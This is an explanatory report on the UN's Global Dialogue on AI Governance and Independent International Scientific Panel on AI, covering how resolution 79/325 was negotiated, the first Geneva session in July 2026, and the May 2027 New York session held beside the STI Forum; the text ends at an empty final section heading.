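# UN DESA, the STI Forum and the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

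## What resolution 79/325 created and how its text was negotiated

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly United Nations meeting where governments, companies, civil society groups and researchers discuss how countries should govern non-military artificial intelligence. The UN General Assembly, in which each of the 193 member states has one vote, set up the Dialogue on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, which also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts who report to the Dialogue every year. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. The next is due in New York on 3–4 May 2027, directly before the STI Forum, the UN's yearly meeting on how science, technology and innovation can serve the Sustainable Development Goals (the targets that member states set for 2030).

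The Department of Economic and Social Affairs (DESA), part of the UN Secretariat in New York, helps organise the STI Forum and houses the secretariat of the Internet Governance Forum, an open yearly meeting on internet policy. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, also part of the UN Secretariat, is newer, has a small staff, and plays a central part in running the Dialogue and the Panel.

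Both new bodies originate in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that member states adopted in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future. In the Compact, governments committed to setting up a scientific panel to assess the impacts, risks and opportunities of AI, and a dialogue involving "Governments and all relevant stakeholders". They left the practical terms for later, including who would sit on the panel, where the dialogue would meet and what it would produce. According to the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *Artificial Intelligence* page, the President of the General Assembly, Philémon Yang, asked the UN ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica in November 2024 to lead negotiations on those terms.

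### The Scientific Panel

The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), has a preamble and twelve numbered paragraphs, the first three of which deal with the Panel. The Panel's 40 members serve for three years in their personal capacity and do not represent a government or an employer. The Secretary-General publishes selection criteria, opens a call for candidates and recommends 40 of them for the Assembly to appoint. In choosing them, the Secretary-General must weigh expertise, disciplinary range, gender and geography, and give "due consideration" to candidates whom governments nominate. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.

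In *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger*, Rahimi-Midani (2025) argued that the cap could shut out strong candidates with two nationalities or overlapping institutional ties, while powerful states could still influence appointments quietly. Both may be true, but AI expertise is concentrated in a few countries and companies, and choosing members on expertise alone, without a cap, could easily have reproduced that concentration.

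Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their independence, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. The resolution has no rule on when a member must stand aside from a piece of work. It also does not require the declarations to be made public, although it does require this for donations.

The Panel produces one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, plus thematic briefs if it thinks them necessary. It synthesises and analyses existing research. So it can set out the evidence on a risk and how strong that evidence is, but it has no mandate to recommend a particular law or treaty. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which collected ideas from the first consultations, described a somewhat broader role that included early warnings about fast-moving technologies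 and new research on gaps in countries' capacity. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), which represents business, wanted a narrower role and asked in its comments on the first full draft for a clear reference to the Panel not conducting new research.

The members elect two Co-Chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three Vice-Chairs. They may also form working groups and consult outside experts informally. Up to twice a year, the Co-Chairs report to the Assembly's plenary in an "interactive dialogue", where governments can comment on the work in progress.

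The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026. Although the resolution had consensus support, the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments. The slate passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Approves 40-Member AI Panel Over U.S. Objection*. The Secretary-General had chosen the members from more than 2,600 candidates. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, of Canada, and the journalist Maria Ressa, of the Philippines, lead the panel.

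### The Global Dialogue

The Assembly described the Dialogue as a platform to discuss international cooperation and share best practices, with two larger aims: helping AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and closing digital divides between and within countries. It listed seven topics:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems;
- gaps in capacity, including access to AI applications and high-performance computing in developing countries;
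- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI;
- the interoperability of different countries' approaches to governance;
- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and human oversight, in line with international law;
- open-source software, open data and open AI models.

Safety is one of the seven topics listed, and development comes up throughout the paragraph. The word "including" introduces the list, so other topics can be added. Two Co-Chairs run each session and choose its main topics. The President of the General Assembly appoints them afresh for each Dialogue, again one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They also write a summary of the session, a common UN practice that records what participants said without any government having to agree to the wording.

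Each Dialogue lasts at most two days and takes place alongside an existing UN meeting, alternating between Geneva and New York. It includes a plenary open to stakeholders, a segment for ministers and other senior officials, the presentation of the Panel's report, and thematic discussions.

Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue may address military AI, and this exclusion became stricter during drafting. In early June 2025 the preamble mentioned the "non-military domain" only in passing, but the final version limited the resolution, and all activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, to that domain. The human rights organisation Global Partners Digital objected that this could exclude many dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military applications, from the new bodies' work. The final text does not define the boundary, though the more natural reading seems to be that it excludes only the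 military use of such systems and leaves their civilian use open to discussion.

The Assembly gave the two bodies no budget of their own. The Secretary-General is to provide secretariat support "within existing resources and mandates", and governments, companies, foundations and other donors may add voluntary contributions, which must be public. In *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, Mishra and Manger (2025) pointed out that the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies had secured only a few posts and relied heavily on voluntary contributions, at a time when the UN was cutting its workforce. They called for clear and consistent vetting of outside funds, because a donor with commercial interests in AI could otherwise use its funding to gain influence.

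The first full draft named the Office, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO to supply the secretariat. Later drafts dropped the names, but a United Nations (2026) announcement of the Geneva session still lists all three as part of the joint secretariat, along with the Secretary-General's executive office but not DESA.

### From elements paper to adoption

Costa Rica's ambassador, Maritza Chan Valverde, and Spain's, Héctor José Gómez Hernández, held their first consultation with governments on 17 January 2025. Progress was slow at first. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025) timetable shows that governments went through the "zero draft", the first full text, five times between 1 April and 12 May. Four revisions followed, numbered rev1 to rev4. The provisions on where the Dialogue should meet and what political result it should lead to changed more than almost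 any others during the negotiations.

| Text (2025) | Where the Dialogue meets | Political output |
|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | Beside existing UN meetings, including in New York and Geneva | Non-binding outputs, of no fixed form |
| Zero draft, 19 March | New York in September 2025, Geneva in 2026 | Co-Chairs' summary only |
| Rev1, 15 May | Geneva in 2026, beside the AI for Good summit; a new "Plenary on AI" decides on later sessions | General Assembly declaration, linked to sessions in New York |
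| Rev2, 4 June | AI for Good in 2026, STI Forum in 2027 | Chapter on AI in the high-level review of the Compact |
| Rev3, 24 June | As in rev2, with alternation between the two cities | Separate resolution on AI governance before the review |
| Rev4, 17 July | As in rev3 | Negotiated declaration, open to endorsement by stakeholders |
| Resolution, 26 August | As in rev3 | "Common understandings", through consultations among governments |

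On 17 July, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) sent rev4 to all missions as the final draft. They placed it under a silence procedure, under which a text counts as agreed if no delegation objects before a deadline, in this case 1 p.m. the next day. At least one delegation presumably objected, because the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025), of 19 August, came with a fifth revision, whose file name carries the date 1 August. The resolution differs from rev4 only in the paragraph on political output.

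Costa Rica and Spain steered the negotiation but did not sponsor the resolution. The President of the General Assembly submitted the draft on 18 August, according to the UN General Assembly's record of the draft. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August, at its 89th plenary meeting, according to the UN General Assembly's record of the adoption. No state insisted on voting against the text, though that does not mean all of them liked it. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, said that the Group's "considerable flexibility" should not be mistaken for a compromise on its priorities, above all capacity-building. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the Panel's scientific independence and the Dialogue's openness to stakeholders. Both statements are in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts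 on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

### How the STI Forum became the venue

The zero draft put the first Dialogue in New York in September 2025, less than six months after the draft appeared. In a letter of 4 April (ARTICLE 19, *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation*, 2025), seven civil society organisations and three academics and policy experts called the choice of New York "deeply concerning" because of the geopolitical context and the risks that activists from poorer countries faced. They asked for "more inclusive and safe venues such as Geneva" for any Dialogue, not just the first.

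Rev1 moved the opening session to Geneva, in 2026, beside the AI for Good summit that the ITU runs there. The summary in CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), from a civil society project that followed the drafts, contains no mention of the STI Forum. It also gives a good reason why the Forum would have been out of place in rev1. That draft proposed a new subsidiary body of the Assembly, the Plenary on AI, which would meet twice a year and decide the date and location of each next Dialogue. Had the Assembly accepted this, there would have been no need to write a venue for 2027 into the resolution. (A later CADE summary has rev1 aiming for a first session in 2025. That conflicts with its own earlier account, and the date belongs to the zero draft.)

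The STI Forum therefore seems to have entered the text on 4 June with rev2, the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities*. Rev2 removed the Plenary on AI, the only body that could have chosen later venues, so the negotiators had to name one themselves. New York was the obvious counterpart to Geneva, and the rule that the Dialogue should meet alongside an existing UN conference narrowed the choice further.

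The drafters gave no reason for pairing the Dialogue with the STI Forum. In the letter that accompanied rev2, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) wrote only that they had worked from member states' edits and from "bridging proposals" on points of divergence. On 6 May 2025 the Economic and Social Council, the UN organ under which the Forum meets, had held a special meeting on AI back-to-back with that year's Forum, according to a letter from the President of the UN Economic and Social Council (2025). Delegates in New York had therefore seen such a pairing work four weeks before it appeared in the draft. The two events also share a subject, since the Dialogue's stated purpose is to make AI serve the Sustainable Development Goals and the Forum is about technology for those same goals. The precedent and the shared subject may explain the choice, but the evidence is circumstantial.

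Rev2 kept the September 2025 date, but only for a "side event" during the Assembly's high-level week. Rev4 changed this to an "informal meeting" to launch the Dialogue, and that meeting took place on 25 September. Rev3 restored the alternation between Geneva and New York, which rev2 had dropped, and added the word "initially" before the two named venues. No host meeting is fixed for 2028 or later. The civil society groups got Geneva for the first session and every second session after that, but did not get New York removed.

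### From a declaration to "common understandings"

The parties disagreed over whether a discussion forum should lead to a text that governments negotiate line by line. Under the zero draft, the only product was the Co-Chairs' summary. Many outside the negotiations preferred that. ICC argued that non-binding outcomes would let participants exchange experience "instead of becoming drawn into negotiations over wording of text". The signatories of the ARTICLE 19 letter also opposed negotiated outcomes, arguing that they would duplicate work on AI elsewhere in the UN.

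Rev1, by contrast, would have had the Co-Chairs hold informal consultations before each Dialogue session in New York, on a declaration for the General Assembly to adopt. The declaration would not have been legally binding, but it would have had the support of the whole membership. With sessions alternating between two cities, the Assembly could have adopted a new declaration every other year.

Rev2 replaced the separate text and the regular schedule with a "substantive chapter on AI governance" in the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, which the Assembly will hold at its session opening in September 2027. AI would still have a guaranteed place in a document that governments had to agree on. But it would be only one of the Compact's subjects, and negotiators could trade concessions on AI for concessions on the others.

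The United Nations' third revision strengthened the clause again, arguably making it the strongest in the series. The President of the Assembly was to appoint two facilitators for consultations on a resolution solely on AI governance, which the Assembly would adopt before the review.

Three weeks later the United Nations' fourth revision replaced the resolution with a declaration "reflecting common understandings on priority areas". The facilitators of the Compact review would lead "intergovernmental negotiations" on the declaration, which would feed into the review. The revision still required the difficult step of negotiating a text, but no longer provided for the Assembly to adopt it. It also introduced a provision for companies, civil society groups and others to endorse the finished declaration, though they would have had no say over its wording.

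The resolution drops the words "declaration" and "negotiations", along with the endorsement by stakeholders. Instead, the second Dialogue's Co-Chairs must consult governments to "agree on common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. They must take into account the summaries of previous Dialogues and contributions from other stakeholders. The resulting understandings are an input to the review and "to further discussions".

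The paragraph still uses the verb "agree", so a Co-Chairs' summary of differing views would not fulfil it. The Co-Chairs, at present the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of the Republic of Korea, must also hold the consultations. By giving this task to the Dialogue's own Co-Chairs instead of the review's facilitators, the Assembly tied the result more closely to the Dialogue, and in particular to the New York session, as rev1 had done. The text no longer specifies what form the result must take. Common understandings could be a document of several pages or a list of headings, and the Assembly need not adopt either. A government that wants a thin result can argue for one without departing from the text.

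The clause on the future of the two bodies softened in a similar way. In drafts up to rev2, the Panel and the Dialogue "shall be reviewed" during the high-level review, but from rev3 on, the continuation of their terms of reference "may be considered and decided upon" there. The Assembly can still change or end the Dialogue in the session that opens in September 2027, but it does not have to consider the question.

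### What stakeholders lost in June and what came back

The sharpest criticism came after rev2. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes*, published on 17 June 2025, called the draft "a clear regression" from rev1 for two reasons. First, rev2 changed how members of the Panel would be appointed. Rev1 had provided for an Independent Appointment Committee of 20, with half nominated by governments and elected by the Plenary on AI and half chosen by the Secretary-General. Rev2 dropped the committee and had the Secretary-General propose a "closed list" to the Assembly. Second, rev2 reduced stakeholders' part in the Dialogue to a single plenary segment.

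The criticism holds up well on appointments but is harder to judge on the Dialogue. Rev1 had "multistakeholder thematic discussions", while rev2 moved the label to a "multi-stakeholder plenary meeting". Rev2 also defined the whole Dialogue as "involving Governments and all relevant stakeholders", so it is hard to read the change as letting governments hold the thematic discussions alone. Much would depend on how the Co-Chairs of each session arranged it.

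Global Partners Digital reported that the Group of 77 and China could not support rev2 either, because they wanted more help for developing countries in shaping their own AI policies and a process centred on member states. Rev3 appeared a week after that report. The new draft spelled out the topic of capacity gaps, added open-source software and open models as the seventh topic, and included a new paragraph under which the two bodies would work with UN agencies to strengthen international cooperation on capacity-building. The timing suggests that these changes were a concession to the developing countries.

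Stakeholders recovered less. Rev2 had only "encouraged" disclosure of interests, but rev3 made it compulsory again; the civil society letter of April had asked for a continuing obligation of that kind. Working groups, outside experts and a second yearly exchange between the Panel and the Assembly also returned. "Closed list" became "list", and the criteria for the open call must be public. The appointment committee did not return, and the resolution's paragraph on the Dialogue's format is almost the same as in rev2, apart from the alternation of cities.

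The resolution is more state-centred on nominations than the draft that Global Partners Digital criticised. Under Rev2, the Secretary-General would have considered nominations from member states "and other nominations". Rev4 omitted both, and the final text restored only nominations from member states. Others can still apply through the open call, but only governments' candidates have a claim to special attention. Some governments had wanted more state control. Rahimi-Midani quotes Iran's position that the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States".

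The resolution left out several requests made in the spring. It lists human rights among its topics but gives no role to the UN's human rights office, and it does not mention the Internet Governance Forum, although the signatories of the April letter had wanted the Dialogue to feed into it. Rahimi-Midani counts only two invitations to stakeholders in eight months of negotiation, each for a couple of hours, and the official timetable supports this, listing sessions on 18 February and 2 April. Both took place before rev1, so the groups that cared most about the appointment committee could comment only from outside the negotiations when it was added to the text and later removed.

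## The first Dialogue in Geneva, July 2026

The General Assembly launched the Dialogue at a three-hour meeting in New York on 25 September 2025, a month after adopting the resolution. The concept note for the meeting, the United Nations' *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives the main argument for a new forum, which is that 118 countries had no part in any of the prominent international initiatives on AI governance. Each delegation was to have three minutes before its microphone cut off automatically, and speakers from outside government were to take regular turns among the states.

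### Preparation and admission

Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, both ambassadors to the UN, co-chaired the first Dialogue. Structured consultations by theme and region began in January 2026, according to IT-Online. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Dialogue counts 1,532 written submissions. Aneja and Gupta (2026) note in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent more than any other stakeholder group. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

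The ITU and UNESCO coordinated the work for this first session. They were two of the four bodies in the joint secretariat, which did not include DESA. The ITU's role made practical sense, since it is based in Geneva and runs the summit that was held alongside the Dialogue.

People from outside government could not register without an affiliation to an organisation. According to the United Nations registration page, NGOs, universities and companies had to provide a signed nomination letter on official letterhead, and the organisers reviewed every registration. These requirements are modest for an established NGO, but they shut out independent researchers and probably many informal community groups. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* rates the Dialogue "partly open", the middle of its three grades. The ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and the Slovak foreign ministry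 contributed money or help in kind for people who could not afford the journey, and the secretariat chose the recipients.

### The two days

The Dialogue met at the Palexpo convention centre on 6 and 7 July. The AI for Good summit, which had separate registration, opened there on the second day. According to the United Nations, more than 3,000 people took part in the Dialogue, including delegations from 163 countries, six heads of state or government, more than 60 ministers, and representatives of over 1,000 non-governmental organisations, companies and other bodies.

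Other counts differ widely. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from an alliance of companies, NGOs and academics, gives 2,200 participants. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars, gives more than 4,200 and links to the UN's FAQ, so the UN has probably revised its figure downwards since. The Dialogue is commonly described as a meeting of all 193 member states. All were invited, but with 163 delegations, at least 30 sent nobody.

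Secretary-General António Guterres opened the session by asking for common baselines for the most advanced AI systems and common methods for evaluating their risks, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. He proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge, under which companies would test any system that children can reach, prevent it from making sexual images of them and connect a child in distress to human help. He also promised to send the Assembly recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, which would pay for skills, data and computing power in poorer countries. He called on AI companies to publish their environmental footprint. Although he acknowledged that the Dialogue was about civilian AI, he also demanded a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

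The Panel then presented its preliminary report, which its members had completed in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Tanner and colleagues pick out two of the report's findings. The first is that the United States has about 75% and China about 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. The second is that AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. Bengio and Ressa, the Panel's Co-Chairs, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

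López and Tammsaar had condensed the resolution's seven topics into four clusters for the thematic discussions. A member state and a stakeholder co-chaired each cluster.

| Cluster | Topics from the resolution | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications | Day 1, two hours |
| Bridging AI divides | Capacity gaps; open-source software, open data and open models | Day 1, two hours |
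| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Safe systems; interoperability of governance approaches | Day 2, three hours |
| Human rights | Human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight | Day 2, three hours |

The two clusters on each day ran in parallel, so a country with a single delegate in Geneva could not follow both the discussion on safety and the one on human rights.

In January, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) warned against filling the two days with scripted national statements. The Co-Chairs largely avoided this. In the timetable on eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, the governmental segments take up three and a half of nearly fifteen hours. However, that is an hour more than in the United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue*. The final timetable also cut the time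 at the end for governments and stakeholders to draw conclusions together from three hours to an hour and a half, while the clusters on safety and human rights gained an hour.

### The Co-Chairs' summary

López and Tammsaar released their 18-page summary on 8 September 2026, according to Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from a research centre at New York University. They saw four areas of "emerging convergence", whose full wording is on the page UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In short:

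- AI holds great promise for sustainable development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so sustained investment and cooperation are essential.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, need attention throughout the life cycle of an AI system.
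- Governing AI takes cooperation among countries and with other stakeholders, and the UN is well placed to host it because every state is a member.

Because governments did not negotiate the summary, it carries less political weight, as Global Partners Digital points out.

None of the four areas is devoted to the safety of advanced AI systems. This is a notable gap, because safety had half a cluster, most non-governmental groups in the consultations ranked it first, and it was the first of Guterres's priorities. The fourth area mentions "interoperable approaches", but nothing in the four comes close to the common baselines and evaluation methods he had asked for. The most likely explanation is that the Co-Chairs heard too little agreement on safety to report any.

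They acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). These differences concern what governments should regulate together, which problems they should take up first, and which institutions they should work through.

Even on human rights, governments may agree less than they appear to. The three lawyers writing for EJIL: Talk! read the national statements and found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the one from the Group of 77 and China. The statements from Japan, Türkiye and a group of states that promotes AI capacity-building also did not mention human rights. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law. The lawyers conclude that a global approach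 based on human rights "divides jurisdictions". Leaving human rights out of a short speech is weak evidence of opposing them, though, and Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77. The statements show that human rights were not a priority for many governments, but those governments could still accept a general sentence about them.

Apart from the summary, the session produced mostly voluntary initiatives. According to the United Nations, governments, companies and other groups entered more than 350 commitments, announcements and projects in an online Partnerships Hub, which had opened in May. Guterres also announced a network for cooperation on capacity-building. He said in his opening speech, according to the United Nations transcript, that more than 20 member states had already nominated centres for it.

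### How observers judged the session

The best argument for the Dialogue is that every government can speak at the UN on formally equal terms. The G7, the OECD and the series of AI summits that began in the United Kingdom each bring together a limited group of countries. The Center on International Cooperation sees the UN's combination of universality and political legitimacy as its advantage over these forums, but acknowledges in the same article that a process open to everyone struggles to get beyond the lowest common denominator. The four areas of convergence support this concern, since it is hard to think of a government that would object to any of them.

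Tanner and colleagues summarise a closed discussion among policy experts on 23 July, where opinions were mixed but mostly favourable. Several participants thought that the Panel's report had taken the UN's debate beyond capacity-building into safety and security. More than one saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape the direction of AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and could not see what it would lead to. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) is more favourable and credits the inclusive format with creating momentum, but the foundation was one of the donors that supported participants' attendance.

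Civil society groups were less satisfied with the format. In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions welcomed the Dialogue as a start. Their main complaint was that governments and other participants had few opportunities to engage with each other directly, and the shortened closing sessions lend some support to this. The coalitions also found that women and Indigenous Peoples had too small a role and that human rights came up unevenly across the clusters. Among other things, they asked for help with visas, confirmation for everyone on a speakers' list, and two weeks' notice of changes to a panel.

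The coalitions also wanted the Co-Chairs' summary to call for bans or moratoria on certain uses of AI, such as biometric mass surveillance and social scoring, and to make precaution the baseline for developing and deploying AI. Neither request appears in the four areas of convergence. This is unsurprising for a summary of common ground among governments and stakeholders, but outsiders cannot easily tell how the Co-Chairs weighed the input they received. According to the Global Network Initiative, participants at a meeting just after the Dialogue asked for more transparency about this.

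Aneja and Gupta, of the research organisation Digital Futures Lab, went further and criticised the substance. They argued that speakers discussed harms without saying which companies or governments were responsible, and that the UN has no authority to turn a discussion into enforceable commitments. They think another forum for discussing harms adds little, because many are already well documented. They want mandatory disclosures from companies and enforceable red lines. Their criticisms are largely right, but their demands would need a different mandate. The Assembly set up a forum for discussion, and López and Tammsaar could not have given it powers of enforcement. Aneja and Gupta also complained that AI in warfare and domestic surveillance was largely missing. The resolution excludes warfare, but not domestic surveillance.

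Commentators also disagree about access to AI. The lawyers at EJIL: Talk! see universal access, together with the ability to govern it, as the one recurring theme on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments, because it fits the UN's work on development. Aneja and Gupta question whether more access is good in itself. They ask who profits when a "brittle and risky technology" spreads, and whether it works in development projects at all. The Co-Chairs' formula of "capacity, not access alone" does not address who profits, but it meets part of the objection, because a country with skilled regulators and engineers is better able to reject a system that does not work.

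### The United States and China

The United States, which had voted against the Panel's appointment in February, took part only at working level in a meeting that drew more than 60 ministers. According to Tanner and colleagues, Katie Strickland, a senior adviser at the White House science office, gave a speech on adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty. Aneja and Gupta write of the United States' "absence" from Geneva, which is too strong given her speech.

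The United States has put more effort into its own group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. At the group's summit in late June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Some smaller states evidently see no need to choose between Pax Silica and the UN Dialogue. Costa Rica, which had co-led the negotiations on resolution 79/325, and El Salvador, whose ambassador co-chaired the Geneva session, both joined Pax Silica at the summit.

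China has been more visible in the UN process, but is also building an alternative to it. The list of opening speakers for the launch in September 2025 included its executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, but no American official. The state news agency Xinhua reported that the Geneva meeting "has called for" an inclusive and collaborative system of global AI governance, although the Dialogue adopted no text and so made no such call. Less than two weeks later, at a conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed in 2025. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which experts noted that no Western and few African countries had joined, and doubted that it involved clear commitments. If it grows, it could still compete with the Dialogue for the attention of developing countries, particularly on capacity-building.

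The consensus of August 2025 had weakened by late November 2026, when the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions, approved a draft resolution on AI governance over the objections of the United States and the European Union. The 79 states that voted in favour were outnumbered by the 57 that voted against and the 47 that abstained combined, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) reports that the draft came from Russia and expressed support for the work of the Panel and the Dialogue. The European Union had backed resolution 79/325 and spoke in Geneva in favour of an independent scientific baseline, so it probably objected to the text of the draft and not to the two bodies.

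## The New York session of May 2027 and the STI Forum

The second Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the twelfth STI Forum follows on 5 and 6 May, according to the United Nations page for the Forum. The eleventh Forum took place in May 2026, though a few pages, such as the Social Science Research Council's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2027*, use that number for the 2027 Forum. The Geneva Dialogue had to produce only a discussion and a summary of it. In New York, governments also have to try to reach agreement, less than six months after their split vote on the Russian draft.

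### How the STI Forum works

The General Assembly provided for the Forum in 2015 in resolution 70/1, which also set out the Sustainable Development Goals. It is part of the Technology Facilitation Mechanism, through which UN bodies help countries find and share technology that serves the Goals. According to the United Nations' *Co-Chairs’ summary of the multi-stakeholder forum on science, technology and innovation* (2026), participants exchange knowledge, look for partners, identify gaps in technology and examine how rapid technological change affects development. They do not negotiate a text.

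The President of the Economic and Social Council convenes the Forum. The President for 2027 is Amar Bendjama, Algeria's ambassador to the UN. The President also appoints two ambassadors as Co-Chairs, who lead the preparations and write a summary of the discussions. The United Nations' *Official Programme* (2026) calls this summary the Forum's official outcome. The summary goes to the high-level political forum on sustainable development, the meeting each July where governments review progress on the Goals. It is not binding, and the 2026 summary states that its contents are not necessarily the views of the Co-Chairs or their governments.

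Two groups organise the event. DESA and the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, jointly convene the first, an inter-agency task team of 51 UN entities. The Secretary-General appoints the second, a group of ten experts from civil society, business and science. In 2026 the experts led the thematic sessions, gave overall guidance and supplied eight short policy briefs.

DESA coordinates the task team with UNCTAD and acts as secretariat to the ten experts. The rest of its work is mostly practical. According to the United Nations page for the 2026 Forum, DESA organised a briefing for governments and stakeholders, held a side event for inventors and thanked a private foundation for financial support. With several partners, it also ran a call for innovations that drew 924 applications. DESA does not choose the Co-Chairs, and the summary is formally theirs. IISD, a think tank that reports on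 UN meetings, lists DESA among the Forum's conveners in *Role of Science, Innovation in Achieving SDGs Explored*, but the Council's President holds the formal power to convene it.

### AI at the May 2026 Forum

Digital policy was already prominent at the Forum in 2025, when speakers presented science and technology as essential to carrying out the Global Digital Compact, according to IISD's *Forum Emphasizes STI as Catalysts for Implementing SDGs, Pact for the Future*. The 2026 Forum was mainly about water and energy. AI was one of two themes in the last thematic session, which lasted two hours and forty minutes.

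A notice from UN Ukraine presented that session as a timely discussion ahead of the 2027 Dialogue. The Co-Chairs' summary does not mention the pairing. It refers only to the preparations for Geneva, in which it reports an emphasis on a platform that reflects different regions, levels of development and policy approaches.

Most of the summary's passage on AI is about access. More than two billion people remain offline, and a small number of countries and companies hold most of the computing power. Open models could spread the benefits more widely, while closed ones risk concentrating them. The summary also argues that AI governance should help countries use AI as well as manage its risks, and that AI cannot make up for weak institutions, poor data or a lack of finance. The passage mentions safety once, in a list with human rights and the public interest. The same paragraph warns against "over-securitization"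 and restrictions on scientific collaboration.

The two keynote speakers were more cautious about the technology itself. Rita Orji, a computer scientist at Dalhousie University in Canada, said that most AI is "designed for the context of abundance", according to IISD. Helmut Habersack, an Austrian river researcher, warned against relying on AI in place of observation and experiment. China, Russia, the European Union and the Group of 77 spoke in the ministerial session, but the United States is not on the list of speakers.

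### What the two meetings share

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reprints the clause of resolution 79/325 that places the Dialogue "back-to-back in the margins of" the Forum. The two events have little in common except a city, a week and probably many delegates, since the diplomats who follow technology at a country's New York mission are likely to attend both.

| | Global Dialogue | STI Forum |
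|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2027 | 3–4 May | 5–6 May |
| Founding resolution | 79/325 (2025) | 70/1 (2015) |
| Subject | Governance of non-military AI | Science, technology and innovation for the Sustainable Development Goals |
| Who appoints the Co-Chairs | President of the General Assembly | President of the Economic and Social Council |
| Who organises it | In 2026, a joint secretariat of four UN bodies | Task team under DESA and UNCTAD, with ten experts |
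| Output | Co-Chairs' summary; in 2027 also common understandings | Co-Chairs' summary |
| Where the output goes | High-level review of the Global Digital Compact | Political forum on the Goals in July |

The Dialogue is much larger than the Forum, although "in the margins" usually describes a small event beside a large one. The Geneva session of the Dialogue had more than 3,000 participants. The 2026 Forum had 420 registered stakeholders and a little over 100 representatives of member states in the room, plus thousands of people watching online.

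The subjects of the two meetings overlap less in 2027 than their pairing suggests. The Forum follows the theme of the July meeting, "just transitions", and the five Goals under review cover education, inequality, consumption and production, life on land, and partnerships. AI is relevant to several of these, but the Goal on industry, innovation and infrastructure, reviewed in 2026, is not among them.

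At a briefing on the Forum in early March 2026, El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López, spoke for both Co-Chairs of the first Dialogue and proposed a closer link between the Forum and the Dialogue. In the United Nations' *Co-Chairs remarks* (2026), she called them "naturally complementary" and suggested that the Forum hold focused sessions on AI, which could gather stakeholders' views and pass concrete ideas to the Dialogue. For 2027, she asked for coherent agendas and "simple channels" to carry ideas between the two events.

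The suggestion suited 2026, when the Forum met in May and the Dialogue in July. In 2027 the Dialogue comes first, so the Forum's conclusions cannot feed into it. They could still inform the consultations on common understandings if those continue after May. The Dialogue could also inform the Forum and, through the Forum's summary, the ministers who meet in July. This would require little more than time on the Forum's opening morning for the Dialogue's Co-Chairs to report.

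### Whether DESA has a role in the Dialogue's secretariat

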